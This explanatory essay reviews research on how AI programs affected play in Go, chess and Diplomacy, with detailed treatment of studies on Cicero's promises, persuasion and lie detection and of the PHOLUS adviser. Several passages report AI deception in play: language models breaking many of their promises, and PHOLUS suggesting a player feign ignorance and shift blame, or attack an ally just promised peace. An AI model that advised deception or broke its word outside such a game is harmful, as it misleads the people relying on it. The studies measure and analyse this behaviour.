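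Over a longer period, the effect of AI looks smaller. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed the first two moves of 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. Variety in these openings reached its lowest point in 2012, before superhuman programs arrived, and rose moderately when they did. The difference between each period's mix of openings and that of the period before spiked in 2018, then fell back to its earlier level. Beheim describes this as a modest and short-lived disruption.

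The change described as "short-lived" may have lasted, because a measure that compares each year with the last returns to normal when players stop changing, even if they never go back to the old openings. The first two moves also leave little room for novelty, since eight openings cover 90% of games. Beheim did find a similar spike and fall in moves 3 to 5, but a corner pattern of eight moves can vary in many more ways.

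### What else could explain the changes?

Most of these studies compare play before and after 2016 or 2017. This shows when play changed, and a sudden change after decades of stability is hard to attribute to chance. But professionals weren't assigned to use AI or go without it, so anything else that happened at about the same time could have contributed.

*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) objects to the claim that AI reduced variety, citing Beheim's finding that opening diversity peaked in the early 1980s and was falling long before AlphaGo, while many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. People who share the same websites and opponents may come to play alike whether or not they use the same AI program. The objection is strong for the first two moves but weaker for the corner patterns in Choi and colleagues' data, where concentration stayed low until 2017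 and then tripled, long after the internet arrived.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) reports a slower trend in what it calls strategic tension, measured in professional games from 1980 to 2026. The researchers divide the board into groups of stones and disputed areas, add a stone at a random empty point, and have KataGo re-estimate who will own each part. They repeat this several times. Two parts of the board have a strong link if their ownership tends to shift together and they are close to each other. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of these links, and it grows when many parts of the board depend on one another at once.

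Tension in professional play has risen towards the level found in strong programs. General improvement can't easily explain this, because among amateurs tension falls as players get better. But the rise began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues connect its start with early programs such as Crazy Stone. I doubt this is the full explanation, since no program of that time could beat a professional in an even game on a full-sized board. Still, tension peaked in 2016–2019, so AlphaGo and its successors may have sped up a change that was already under way.

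The comparison with players in the military is still the best evidence on whether AI changed how people play Go, because it covers players with and without access to AI in the same months. But it is limited to one country and one measure, and it can't separate AlphaGo's influence from that of the tools that followed.

### Chess players who ask for feedback

Chess programs had been far stronger than people for years before AlphaGo, so chess offers no clear before-and-after comparison. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, instead looked at who asks for a program's analysis. Players on the website Lichess can ask Stockfish, a very strong chess engine, to analyse a finished game. Riedl and Bogert collected 403,010 games that about 52,000 people played against bots, and used Stockfish to score the accuracy of the people's moves.

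Players asked for analysis after 21% of their wins but only 11% of their losses. On average, past feedback made no difference to later accuracy. Players who analysed their losses improved slightly, while those who analysed their wins got slightly worse. Both effects disappeared when Riedl and Bogert corrected for the likelihood that keen players seek feedback and would improve anyway.

That correction requires a factor that affects whether people use the analysis but doesn't otherwise affect how they play. One of the study's two factors was whether a player had ever tried the feature before. Keen players probably discover it sooner, so this factor may carry some of the bias it is meant to remove. I would treat the result as a reason not to credit AI with everything its users learn, but as weaker evidence that feedback teaches nothing.

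Riedl and Bogert used a stronger design to study variety. Lichess made 42 major updates between 2020 and 2023, of which 24 concerned the analysis feature. In the 15 days after those 24 updates, the variety of openings fell by 0.14 standard deviations, whereas it rose by 0.19 after the other 18. Over 30 days, the fall was larger, at 0.27. Players couldn't easily have timed their behaviour around the updates, so a causal reading is more reasonable than in the Go studies. However, the updates were sorted crudely, with one counted as relevant if its release notes contained the word "analysis".

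Chess experts have a similar impression. In a survey reported in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in style.

### A quality score assumes an aim

All the quality scores above rate moves by one result, on the assumption that the player wants it. That assumption is usually safe in Go, because a player who wants to win should care about the chance of winning. But the choice of result matters even there. Cerioli and colleagues tried counting a move as an error if it lost at least three points of territory. By this count, programs in computer tournaments made errors on 21% of their moves and human professionals on 5%.

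The programs' error rate was four times as high because of how they play once a game is nearly decided. Many of them maximise the chance of winning rather than the margin, so when far ahead they give up points to make the win safer. They also tend to play on in hopeless positions, where human professionals resign. When Cerioli and colleagues kept only the part of each game in which both sides still had a real chance, the programs' error rate fell to 2.1%, against 4.4% for the humans.

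People, too, can have aims that a score doesn't measure. The clearest example is from Diplomacy. Markus Zijlstra is an expert player who was involved in developing Cicero. In *AI Finds A Way*, he describes what he learned from Diplodocus, another program that Meta introduced in 2022. Diplodocus plays Gunboat Diplomacy, a version in which players may not talk and must guess one another's intentions from their moves.

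Experienced players usually defend their home centres, the supply centres they start with, because they can build new units only there. Diplodocus often abandoned them to seize areas that were easier to hold. In one game as England, it gave up its whole homeland, later retook it and finished in an extremely strong position. Zijlstra adopted a milder version of this strategy. When attacked, he now heads for "safe areas", mainly Scandinavia and Iberia, and he looks early for alliances that will let him reach them. He says this was generally effective and helped him match the program's results for a long time in one tournament.

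Zijlstra stopped short of adopting Diplodocus's opening for Germany. Germany normally relies on armies, but Diplodocus built mostly fleets and sent them to attack Scandinavia. Fleets are of little use in defending Germany, so the plan depended on France leaving the weak western border alone. Most French players did, because they didn't see a Germany full of fleets as a threat. Zijlstra suspects that experienced players, himself included, would raise their average results by playing this way. He still won't do it, because he hates the idea that he "could be throwing away a game" he would otherwise have done very well in.

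Some invented numbers show what a quality score would make of this. Suppose the fleet opening brings 60 points out of 100 in half of his games and 10 in the other half, while his usual opening brings 30 every time. The fleet opening averages 35. A measure built like the Decision Quality Index, but using expected score, would give his usual opening

100 − (35 − 30) = 95

and would therefore record a five-point error every time he played Germany.

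Now suppose he cares about steady results as well as high ones, and values an opening at its average minus *c* times its standard deviation. The fleet opening has a standard deviation of 25, so it is worth 35 − 25*c* to him, and his usual opening is worth 30. If *c* is more than 0.2, he is right by his own standard to refuse the fleets, and a program that talked him out of it would make him worse off.

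This conflict can't arise in the same way in a game that ends only in a win or a loss. In such a game, the chance of winning determines both the average result and the spread of results, so a player who wants only to win has no reason to prefer a steadier move with a lower chance of winning. The player might still refuse a move they couldn't follow up. Diplomacy has many possible results between winning outright and being eliminated, so players in the same position can want different things.

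Zijlstra doesn't seem to be making a mistake when he rejects the opening. A mistake usually involves not knowing about the better option or misjudging it, but he has seen the opening, thinks it would probably improve his average result, and can explain why he doesn't want it. His choice may still be a habit that has persisted after the reason for it is gone, since he says himself that players learn from experience to avoid all-in alliances. If he said he cared only about his average result, a coach would be right to question the choice.

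This is one player's account from memory, in a collection of anecdotes chosen because they were surprising, so it doesn't show how common such refusals are. It fits a wider pattern that *AI Finds A Way* describes, in which programs trained on reward accept thin safety margins while people give more weight to the worst case.

The poker program Libratus, which beat top professionals in 2017, made bets many times the size of the pot. Strong players had avoided such "overbets" because they associated them with bad play. According to Noam Brown, who led the team behind Libratus, the professionals it beat left the match intending to overbet more, and overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

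A researcher who had only the records of Zijlstra's games would see that he started to run for Scandinavia when attacked but never built the German fleets. The researcher would probably conclude that Zijlstra had learned half of what he could from Diplodocus.

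## How can a player's intention be measured, and what did it show about Cicero?

Zijlstra could explain why he refused to build German fleets, but the records of his games show only his moves. One way to measure intention is to have players write down their plans before anyone has talked to them. Wongkamjan and colleagues did this in their 2024 study of Cicero, then compared the plans with what the players said and did. The method captures intention only one move at a time, but it showed that Cicero, which won most of the games, persuaded people to change their moves about half as often as human players did.

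### Three records of each turn

For every turn, the study recorded the *initial orders* a player entered before negotiation, the messages from ten minutes of private conversation, and the *final orders* the player submitted when the turn ended.

The researchers logged the planned moves behind Cicero's messages and used them as its initial orders, so they did not have to ask it for its plans. They collected 1,328 records of intention from people and 2,632 from Cicero.

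The records from people and from Cicero aren't quite equivalent. A person's initial orders show their plan at one moment. Cicero keeps updating its plan during the conversation, so a full log can also show when the plan changed. People may also enter their initial orders carelessly, since only the final ones count, or hold to a plan more firmly once they have written it down.

### Broken commitments and persuasion

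The study's two main measures compare lists of moves. Suppose player *i* sends player *j* a message that names an action *a*. A player's initial orders are I, and the final orders are F.

Broken commitment = 1 if *i* promised *a* and *a* ∉ Fᵢ; otherwise 0

Persuasion = 1 if *i* suggested *a* to *j*, *a* ∈ Fⱼ and *a* ∉ Iⱼ; otherwise 0

Take England's offer to support a German move into Sweden. Germany's fleet is in the Skagerrak, the sea region next to Sweden, and its initial orders send it to the North Sea instead. When Germany agrees to England's proposal, this counts as promising to go to Sweden. The scores depend on where the fleet ends up:

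| Germany's final order | Did England persuade Germany? | Did Germany break a commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| To Sweden, as agreed | 1 | 0 |
| To the North Sea, as first planned | 0 | 1 |
| To Norway, attacking England | 0 | 1 |
| To Denmark, to defend against France | 0 | 1 |

Wongkamjan and colleagues deliberately give Germany the same score whether it breaks a promise to England to betray it or to defend itself against France. England may have planned its turn around the promise, so it loses out either way if Germany changes course without telling it.

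Researchers need to check separately whether England kept its promise. If Germany moves to Sweden but England's final orders don't include the promised support, England has persuaded Germany and broken a commitment.

The definition of persuasion depends mainly on the initial orders. If Germany had planned to enter Sweden all along, the same conversation and final move would score 0. A researcher without the initial orders would then have credited England for a move that Germany was going to make anyway.

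A score of 1 still doesn't prove that England's message changed Germany's mind. Russia might have suggested the same move, or Germany might have decided against the North Sea after looking at the board again. The score also doesn't depend on whether the move was good for Germany, so helpful advice and a trap count equally.

### Turning messages into moves

To apply the definitions to thousands of messages, the researchers needed software that could find the promised and requested moves. They used Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which represents a sentence's meaning as a graph that a program can read. For England's message "I will support you there", the graph has to show that the English fleet in Norway will support a German fleet's move to Sweden. The sentence contains none of these details, so the human annotators who prepared the training examples could see who was writing, the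 season and the state of the board.

Players leave out a lot because they are looking at the same map. Of the 8,878 annotated utterances, only 598 (7%) contained all the information needed. Another 3,868 contained relevant information but lacked a detail, such as which unit would move or what the player was agreeing to.

The researchers then trained a parser, a program that produces the graphs automatically. They scored it with SMATCH, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how far the parser's graphs overlap with those of the annotators:

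| Version of the parser | SMATCH score |
|---|---|
| Trained on general English | 22.8 |
| Trained on Diplomacy messages | 61.9 |
| Also given the context, such as who is writing to whom | 64.6 |
| With sender and recipient encoded separately | 65.4 |
| With countries in place of pronouns and full names in place of abbreviations | 66.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training the parser on messages written by Diplomacy players. The final score doesn't mean that the parser parsed two-thirds of the messages correctly, because a graph with the right destination but the wrong unit still adds to the score. For measuring intention, the accuracy of the final judgments about promises and persuasion matters more.

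### How often the verdicts were right

Experts checked 4,792 messages by hand and found 28 broken commitments. The software found 20 of these and raised 19 false alarms. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was therefore 20/39, or 0.51. Its recall, the share of real cases it found, was 20/28, or 0.71. For detecting persuasion, its precision was 0.81 and its recall was 0.72.

The software wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the messages that the experts had cleared, but broken commitments were so rare that about half of its flags were wrong. A single flag is therefore unreliable, though comparisons between groups can still be informative if the errors affect each group equally. The estimate of recall is also imprecise because it is based on only 28 real cases, and the true value could easily lie anywhere between 0.53 and 0.85.

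Some errors come from the parser. Italy told Turkey that if its unit was forced out of Serbia, it would retreat as Turkey had asked. The parser recorded this as a promise to move to Serbia. When a player replied only "Sure", the parser sometimes output a made-up move as the one the player had agreed to.

Other errors would remain even with a perfect parser. When Turkey, played by Cicero, proposed a lasting alliance, the human playing Italy replied "Of course!" and offered to work against Austria. Italy was deceiving Turkey, but had not named a specific move that could be checked against the final orders. In another game, France and Germany agreed over a long conversation to keep their armies out of border regions such as the Ruhr, and Germany then moved into the Ruhr. The software looked back only to the previous message, so it couldn't detect an agreement spread over several messages.

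It also can't identify an honest change of mind. One English player wrote "Yeah I am holding London" and marked the message as truthful, then moved the army to Edinburgh. The software correctly reported a broken commitment under the definition, but the player had apparently meant what they said. The single record of initial orders can't settle such a case because it dates from before the conversation, but a second record taken when the player sent the message could.

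Lies and broken commitments overlap very little. In a sample of 1,611 messages, senders marked 75 as lies and the experts identified 16 as deceptive, but only three messages were in both groups. This is partly because people often lie about things other than moves. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted 842 messages that players in earlier, all-human games had marked as lies. Only 286 of them, about a third, were about moves. The rest included false excuses and pretended loyalty.

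### Twenty-four games with people

The researchers ran 24 games, in which humans filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. Each game had two to four people, recruited from Diplomacy forums and paid at least $70 for about three hours. The human players knew they would be playing with a bot, unlike Cicero's earlier opponents in Meta's league. They guessed which opponents were human, marked each message they sent as a truth, a lie or neutral, and marked each one they received as a truth or a lie.

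Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, though it held most of the seats and would have won about 14 if every seat had had the same chance. For each of the seven powers, Cicero also finished with more supply centres on average than people did. The difference was small for Italy (4.1 centres against 3.9) and large for Austria (7.9 against 1.0).

Its record in conversation was much weaker:

| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
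|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People and Cicero each tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages, so Cicero wasn't simply more reluctant to ask. The rates imply that people persuaded each other roughly 40 times and Cicero persuaded people roughly 60 times. These numbers are small, but a twofold difference is hard to explain by luck alone.

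It is less clear whether Cicero wrote worse arguments, because people who suspected they were talking to a machine may have discounted whatever it said. The results with Cicero as the recipient are weak evidence for this, because the human advantage nearly disappears there (8.6% against 7.0%). If people's suggestions were twice as good, Cicero should have accepted more of them too. But Cicero may respond so little to anyone that it accepts good and bad suggestions at similar rates.

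The finding that Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did looks fairly robust despite the false alarms. If false alarms affected 0.4% of everyone's messages, subtracting them leaves broken commitments in about 0.4% of Cicero's messages to people and 0.8% of people's messages to Cicero, which widens the relative gap. The finding would be in doubt only if the parser misread people much more often than it misread Cicero. That is possible, because the researchers report the parser's accuracy only for all players combined.

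It is also unclear how well people recognised Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues report an F-score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end. They conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know that such programs exist. But Cicero filled about two-thirds of the seats opposite a typical human player, so if the score measures success at finding bots, someone who called every opponent a bot would have scored about 0.8. People who had played against Cicero before did better than newcomers, which is clearer evidence of recognition.

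### Suspicion and honesty

People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from humans. Yet Cicero broke its commitments about half as often as humans did.

Recipients' suspicions are a very poor guide to who was lying. Of the 2,276 messages that people sent to one another, recipients suspected 162 and senders admitted that 45 were lies, but only five messages were in both groups. Picking 162 messages at random would have included about three of the lies.

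People also lied more to Cicero than to each other. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 45 of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people sent. But people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. They marked about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero as lies and 2.0% of their messages to other people, which is a smaller gap. The researchers suggest that people lied more to Cicero because they expected it not to hold grudges.

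In *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, Lee quotes Jonathan May, a co-author of the study, calling Cicero's messages "garbage" and adding, "It's not reflective of what it's actually doing." That seems too strong for promises about the current turn's moves, since the broken-commitment figures show that Cicero mostly did what it had said it would do.

May's remark fits better with what Cicero said about later turns. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that the moves Cicero intended for those turns came from a model that imitated human players, not from its planner. So when Cicero discussed where an ally should attack next year, it was saying what a person might say in that position, without a worked-out plan. A partner who took such talk seriously could easily have felt deceived, even if Cicero had kept every promise about the current turn.

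### Taking the language away

If Cicero persuades people so rarely, perhaps it doesn't need to talk at all. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested this in 180 games with Cicero in all seven seats. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four played in silence. The three talkers had one of these abilities, each used in 60 games:

- full natural language, as in Meta's version
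- only messages about game actions, the kind that AMR can represent
- random messages from old games, matched to the sender, the recipient and the year

The random messages serve as a baseline because they look like Diplomacy conversation but have almost no connection to the game in progress. The researchers then used a regression to separate the effect of the messages from the effect of the power each copy played.

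Neither kind of meaningful message gave a statistically significant advantage over random ones. The better of the two, messages about game actions only, added an estimated 0.2 supply centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

Language may still have made a difference. The top of the interval is a gain of 0.9 centres, which would be meaningful when the average player holds just under five. The games also tested only whether copies of Cicero benefit from talking to one another, and the persuasion figures suggest that messages hardly influence them. A person, by contrast, might refuse to support a player who sends nonsense. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned to test this more directly with 5 to 10 games in which Cicero would play against people and could send only messages about moves.

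### What the wins had hidden

The 2024 study suggests that Cicero did well in Meta's league because it chose its moves so well that mediocre negotiation was enough. The league results had seemed to show that Cicero was good at negotiation, but a final score can't distinguish between these explanations, because a player can gain supply centres through either an ally's help or a clever attack.

The wins also didn't show what it was like to work with Cicero. In 42 survey responses, 52% disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, compared with 31% for other players. While 45% agreed that human players had communicated transparently, only 17% agreed that the AIs had. These answers seem to conflict with Meta's remark that people often favoured working with Cicero over other humans, but both could be true because Meta's players didn't know they were dealing with a program.

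### Looking beyond named moves

Later researchers have tried to detect some of the promises that the 2024 software missed. *Democratizing Diplomacy* uses one language model to find promises in a player's messages and another to judge whether the next orders kept them. The second model can consider promises not to attack or interfere, which don't correspond to any single move. In games between language models, the share of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2. The models broke most of their promises of support but kept most of their promises of neutrality.

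These rates are not directly comparable with Cicero's much lower 0.76%, because they are shares of promises and Cicero's is a share of all messages. The judges' accuracy is also uncertain. Three judges agreed on 84% of a sample of 50 messages, but all three were the same model at different settings, so they may have made the same mistakes. They also checked only the next set of orders, so a promise of lasting friendship counted as kept if the player honored it for one turn.

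The 2025 study by Wongkamjan and colleagues instead asks who would gain from a lie. It uses Cicero's value function, a learned estimate of how well a player will do from a given position and set of moves. Suppose a sender asks a recipient to play *x̂* and promises to play *ŷ* in return. Let *x* be what the recipient would otherwise have done and *y* what the sender might do instead of keeping the promise. With *u* for the value to each player, the method calculates:

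Bait = u_recipient(x̂, ŷ) − u_recipient(x, ŷ)

Switch = u_recipient(x̂, ŷ) − u_recipient(x̂, y)

Edge = u_sender(x̂, y) − u_sender(x, y)

In the Sweden example, the bait is what Germany would gain by going to Sweden if England keeps its word. The switch is what Germany would lose by going if England breaks its word. The edge is what England would gain by luring the German fleet there and then breaking its word. A small neural network uses these three numbers and the wording of the message to predict whether the message is a lie.

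In 1,000 messages containing 80 lies, the system caught 19 of the lies and made one false accusation. A language model asked to judge the messages directly flagged nearly half of all the messages, but it was an 8-billion-parameter Llama, far weaker than current models. Of the 61 lies the system missed, 41 had no proposed move for it to evaluate. Correcting the parser's output by hand raised the share of lies caught only from 24% to 30%, so better parsing alone would still leave most lies undetected.

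The one false accusation concerned Germany's promise not to interfere with a Russian manoeuvre. Germany could have gained in the short term by breaking the promise, but kept it. An incentive to lie is evidence of an intention to lie, but some players who have that incentive still keep their promises.

### Labelling negotiation tactics

Much Diplomacy conversation consists of apologies, flattery, gossip and argument, which neither AMR nor a value function handles well. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to label messages by tactic, with a list adapted from *It Takes Two to Negotiate* (Jaidka, Ahuja and Ng, 2023). For each message, the model answers eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sender discusses a move by either player, gives reasons for a move, builds rapport, apologises or passes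 on information about other players.

To test the labels, three of the researchers marked 128 messages themselves. Their agreement was 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. With detailed instructions and some examples, the best language model, Qwen3-8B, produced labels that agreed with the researchers' much better than paid crowd workers' labels did. It was good at recognising apologies and compliments but worse at recognising personal thoughts.

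Li and colleagues then labelled the messages in about 4,000 human games. Each of the eight tactics correlated with gaining supply centres in the same year, most strongly discussing moves (0.24) and building rapport (0.20). But players who wrote more used more of every tactic. After the researchers controlled for message length, discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with gains, while giving reasons, reassuring people and sharing information were associated with losses.

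Even the adjusted results don't show that a tactic wins centres, because a player whose attack is going well has more moves to discuss and may find it easier to be friendly. Li and colleagues partly address this by comparing eventual winners and losers who held the same number of centres at the time. Among players with five or six centres, the winners communicated more. They could still have been in better positions, since some of the losers' centres may have been under attack.

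The labels capture what a message is about and how it sounds, but they don't fully capture what the sender intends. With the basic version of the instructions, the model's input is a single statement, without the board, the rest of the conversation or the orders that followed. England's offer to support Germany into Sweden would count as discussing a move whether England meant it or not. The question about rapport is whether the sender *wants* to build it, but the model has to answer from the words alone, and a player who is about to attack has good reason to sound friendly.

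The same gap appears in two cases that Li and colleagues call successful persuasion. In one, Turkey apologises to Russia for an earlier betrayal, proposes an alliance and suggests attacking Warsaw or Moscow. Russia then orders attacks on both, and Turkey supports the one on Moscow. Turkey may well have persuaded Russia, which showed interest during the conversation by asking for help with a move to Moscow. But the archive has no initial orders, so Russia may have been planning to attack Moscow before Turkey wrote, and it is impossible to tell whether this was persuasion by the 2024 definition.

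Tactic labels could be more useful alongside initial orders than in place of them. They describe messages that don't mention a specific move, which the 2024 definitions leave out. With both, a researcher could check, for example, whether players are more likely to change their plans after an apology than after an argument.

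## How does an adviser use a player's moves and messages?

Researchers studied Cicero by comparing initial orders, messages and final orders after the games had ended, but an adviser can read a player's initial orders and messages during the turn. PHOLUS does this, and it uses the moves a player has entered when it suggests messages. However, the moves it suggests are the ones Cicero would make in the player's place. CTRL-D, a lie detector from the same group, reflects the player's own plans even less, because it assumes that the player was going to make a strong move.

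### What earlier companions adapted to

Gu and colleagues present PHOLUS as an advance on helpers that ignored player intention. They cite two works on companions in video games, and one is a survey of teammate agents built by others, McGee and Abraham's *Real-time team-mate AI in games* (2010). McGee and Abraham wanted to distinguish agents that are merely on the same side from agents that coordinate their decisions with their teammates' behaviour and intentions. They made much the same complaint as Gu and colleagues 14 years earlier, so their survey isn't an example of a helper that ignores intention.

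*Leveraging Communication for Player Modeling and Cooperative Play* (Sarratt, 2014) reports a finding from McGee and Abraham's survey that many AI teammates simply pursue the same goal as the player, without perceiving or predicting what the player does. Some only look cooperative. For example, a computer-controlled soldier who shouts "Flanking" while running around a corner seems to be carrying out a joint plan, but the player has to notice and provide covering fire. Abraham and McGee's own teammate, built for the game Capture the Gunner, did respond to the player. It chose among prewritten behaviours based on the player's position relative to the teammate and the opponent.

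The second work is Tremblay and Verbrugge's 2013 companion for shooting games, which Gu and colleagues describe as adjusting its behaviour to the player's experience. "Experience" could mean the player's skill or how the fight is going for them, but neither is an aim. This may not matter much in a shooting game, where the level usually sets the player's aim, which is to survive and reach the end. In Diplomacy, two players in the same position can want different things, so a helper that adapts only to skill and situation leaves out more than it would in a shooting game.

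Gu and colleagues are therefore roughly right about the companions they cite, but Sarratt names two others that did try to work out what the player wanted. Nguyen and colleagues (2011) treated a player's possible goals as states that the player could move between, and had the companion act accordingly. Macindoe and colleagues (2012) treated the goal as hidden from the companion, which had to estimate it from the player's actions.

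The basic reasoning is simple. Suppose a companion starts out thinking that a player is equally likely to be heading for a key or for an exit. The player turns left, as 80% of players who want the key would do, but only 20% of those who want the exit. The companion should now put the chance of the key at 80%, and it can go and clear the path there. (These numbers are invented.)

Neither system shows that the problem was solved. Nguyen and colleagues' method became too slow as the number of possible game situations grew. Macindoe and colleagues tested theirs with simulated humans who had one of three goals and never changed their minds. *A Framework for Complementary Companion Character Behavior in Video Games* (2018) still described companions that help the player with complementary actions as "rarely successful in practice". These systems were also teammates that act in the game, so Gu and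 colleagues could fairly reply that their claim was about software that gives guidance. But the idea of inferring a player's goal and using it to help was at least 13 years old when they wrote.

### How PHOLUS produces its advice

PHOLUS follows the game from one player's seat. It runs Cicero as if Cicero held that seat, but it can't submit orders or send messages. A turn goes like this:

1. The player enters planned moves, before talking to anyone.
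2. PHOLUS takes the board and the player's conversations so far and works out what Cicero would do.
3. It shows the player a suggested set of moves, a suggested message, both or neither, depending on a setting that the researchers draw at random for each player and turn.
4. The player uses the advice, edits it or ignores it.
5. Whenever the player sends a message, PHOLUS recalculates the advice.
6. The player can change the planned moves until the turn ends, after ten minutes.

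Cicero's own routine differs slightly from the fifth step. The Decoder explains that Cicero recalculates its plan each time it sends *or receives* a message, but Gu and colleagues mention only messages the player sends. If only those messages update the advice, an offer from Turkey wouldn't affect it until the player had replied, so the player would have to answer the offer without help.

The two kinds of advice draw on different information:

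| | Move advice | Message advice |
|---|---|---|
| What the player sees | One order for each unit | Whom to write to, and a text |
| What it is based on | Cicero's estimate of which moves will score best | The moves the player has entered |
| Would it change if the player entered different moves? | Not directly | Yes, it could |

Message advice depends more on what the player intends. When Cicero plays for itself, its planner supplies the sender's half of the intent behind each message, whereas PHOLUS infers that half from the moves the player has entered. In Meta's example of a French move into Burgundy, the message is a request for England's support. If the French player had entered an attack on Italy, that request would be useless, and the language model would probably write something else.

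The quality of message advice therefore depends on how seriously the player treats the first set of orders. The adviser suggests messages that support those orders, even if the player entered arbitrary legal moves and intends to fix them later. Even a careful set of orders covers only one turn. An order to move into Burgundy, for example, doesn't show whether the player wants to destroy France or only pass through to reach someone else.

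### How a promise can lead to advice to break it

When Cicero advises a player on moves, it uses the player's messages mainly to predict what the other players will do, then looks for the best reply. A promise of peace can therefore make an attack look more attractive, because the other side is likely to defend less.

Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose an Austrian army in Trieste can attack Venice, which belongs to Italy, or make a safe move worth 0.2 points. The attack gains 1 point if Italy has left Venice undefended and costs 1 point if it hasn't. Before anyone talks, Cicero puts the chance of a defence at 50%, so the attack is worth

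0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0

and the safe move is better. The Austrian player then promises Italy a lasting peace, and means it. Cicero now expects Italy to defend Venice only 20% of the time. The attack is worth

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

so it becomes the recommended move. The player has announced a wish for peace, and the adviser has responded by recommending war.

Two features of Cicero help keep its moves consistent with its messages. Its planner penalizes moves that stray from how people usually play, and people who have just promised peace usually keep it for at least a turn, though the penalty on Cicero's own moves is small. Cicero also normally plans its moves first and then writes messages that fit the plan, which is probably why it broke so few commitments in the 2024 study. With PHOLUS, the person writes the messages and Cicero's planner picks the moves, so nothing forces them to match.

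This may be why PHOLUS sometimes recommended hostile moves against a prospective ally. Gu and colleagues suspect that the advice serves Cicero's intentions more than the player's, and they trace Cicero's intentions to the strong moves in its training data. That could well be part of the explanation, but the calculation above suggests that even perfect training data could lead to such advice if the planner chooses the best reply and gives the friendship itself no value.

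A player who has entered friendly moves might get both kinds of advice at once and find that they conflict. For example, the adviser might suggest a warm message to Italy and an order to attack Venice.

### An Austrian opening

Gu and colleagues illustrate PHOLUS with the first turn of a game, seen from Austria's side. Austria starts with three units and three neighbours that might attack it: Italy to the west, Russia to the north-east and Turkey beyond the Balkans. It can't fight all of them at once, so its opening moves usually depend on whom it can trust.

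The player first enters a set of opening moves. PHOLUS then suggests a message proposing an alliance with Italy, along with moves that commit two units against Turkey. The player uses the message to offer Italy the alliance. But in the final orders, the player sends only one of the two units against Turkey and uses the other to guard against a possible Russian attack.

The advice had some influence, since the player changed the orders they first entered, but the reason they kept a unit back is less clear. Perhaps the player thought a Russian attack was more likely than Cicero predicted. Or perhaps they agreed with Cicero's estimate but cared more about avoiding an early disaster, much as Zijlstra did when he refused to build German fleets. In the first case, a good adviser might show its estimate of what Russia will do and let the player reconsider. In the second, the player already accepts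 the estimate, so the adviser should look for the best way to attack Turkey with one unit. PHOLUS cannot tell these cases apart, so on the next turn it will again recommend whichever moves Cicero rates highest.

The alliance with Italy has a similar problem. The player may intend it to last for years, but PHOLUS suggested it because a friendly message to Italy suited the current position. If attacking Italy looks better two turns later, the move advice will switch to an attack, even if the player still wants the alliance.

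### Aims that PHOLUS can't take in

Since PHOLUS can't work from a high-level goal, Gu and colleagues propose inferring such long-term aims from what the player enters, then fitting both moves and messages to them. They also point out that the current design most disadvantages players who would give up some of their own advantage for a gain they share with an ally.

Players noticed the limit too. In the survey after the games, they said the move advice was sometimes short-sighted in complicated positions because it did not account for how allies would interact. They found the message advice adequate for quick, simple exchanges but often at odds with their alliances and intentions.

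The messages that players sent instead show how this happened. Gu and colleagues compared each suggestion with the player's actual message, using AMR graphs and the SMATCH overlap score, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Three of their examples are:

| Suggested message | What the player sent | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Germany tells Italy that it can't help, because it has to keep France out of Burgundy | The same refusal and reason, with an apology and an offer to help next turn | 0.56 |
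| Italy warns Turkey that Russia is going to attack | Italy's own plan to hold Marseilles | 0.55 |
| Italy asks England whether it will take Belgium | Agreement to get rid of France | 0.40 |

The German player shared the adviser's aim and improved on the wording. The apology and the offer of later help are meant to protect a relationship, which Cicero doesn't plan for. In the second case, the Italian player dropped the suggestion and talked about something else. Yet the two scores are almost identical. The overlap score is a poor guide to whether a suggestion fitted what the player wanted, because it measures how similar the content of two messages is, and a player can reject a suggestion's purpose while still writing about the same armies. In the third case, the suggestion was a question about a single move, while the player was already discussing which country to eliminate.

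In another example, the player controlling Italy refused to lie. Italy had captured Warsaw from Russia but expected to lose it, since Russia had stronger forces nearby. When Russia asked about the unexpected attack, PHOLUS suggested pretending not to understand and shifting the blame. The player instead asked Turkey for support in holding Warsaw. This was perhaps the better use of the time, because Turkish support was more likely than an excuse to keep Russia out of Warsaw.

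An obvious remedy is to ask the player, as Sarratt proposed for game companions in 2014. Inferring a player's goal from behaviour can take a long time, especially when the player has several goals at once, because the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. A question such as "How do you feel about X?" could rule out most of them in a few seconds. Sarratt suggested asking early in a game, when there is little behaviour to go on, or later if the player's behaviour stops fitting any likely goal. The proposal was a doctoral research plan written before the trials with people, so it doesn't show that asking works. But the argument for asking is especially strong in Diplomacy, where players already spend most of the turn typing and could add one more sentence with little effort.

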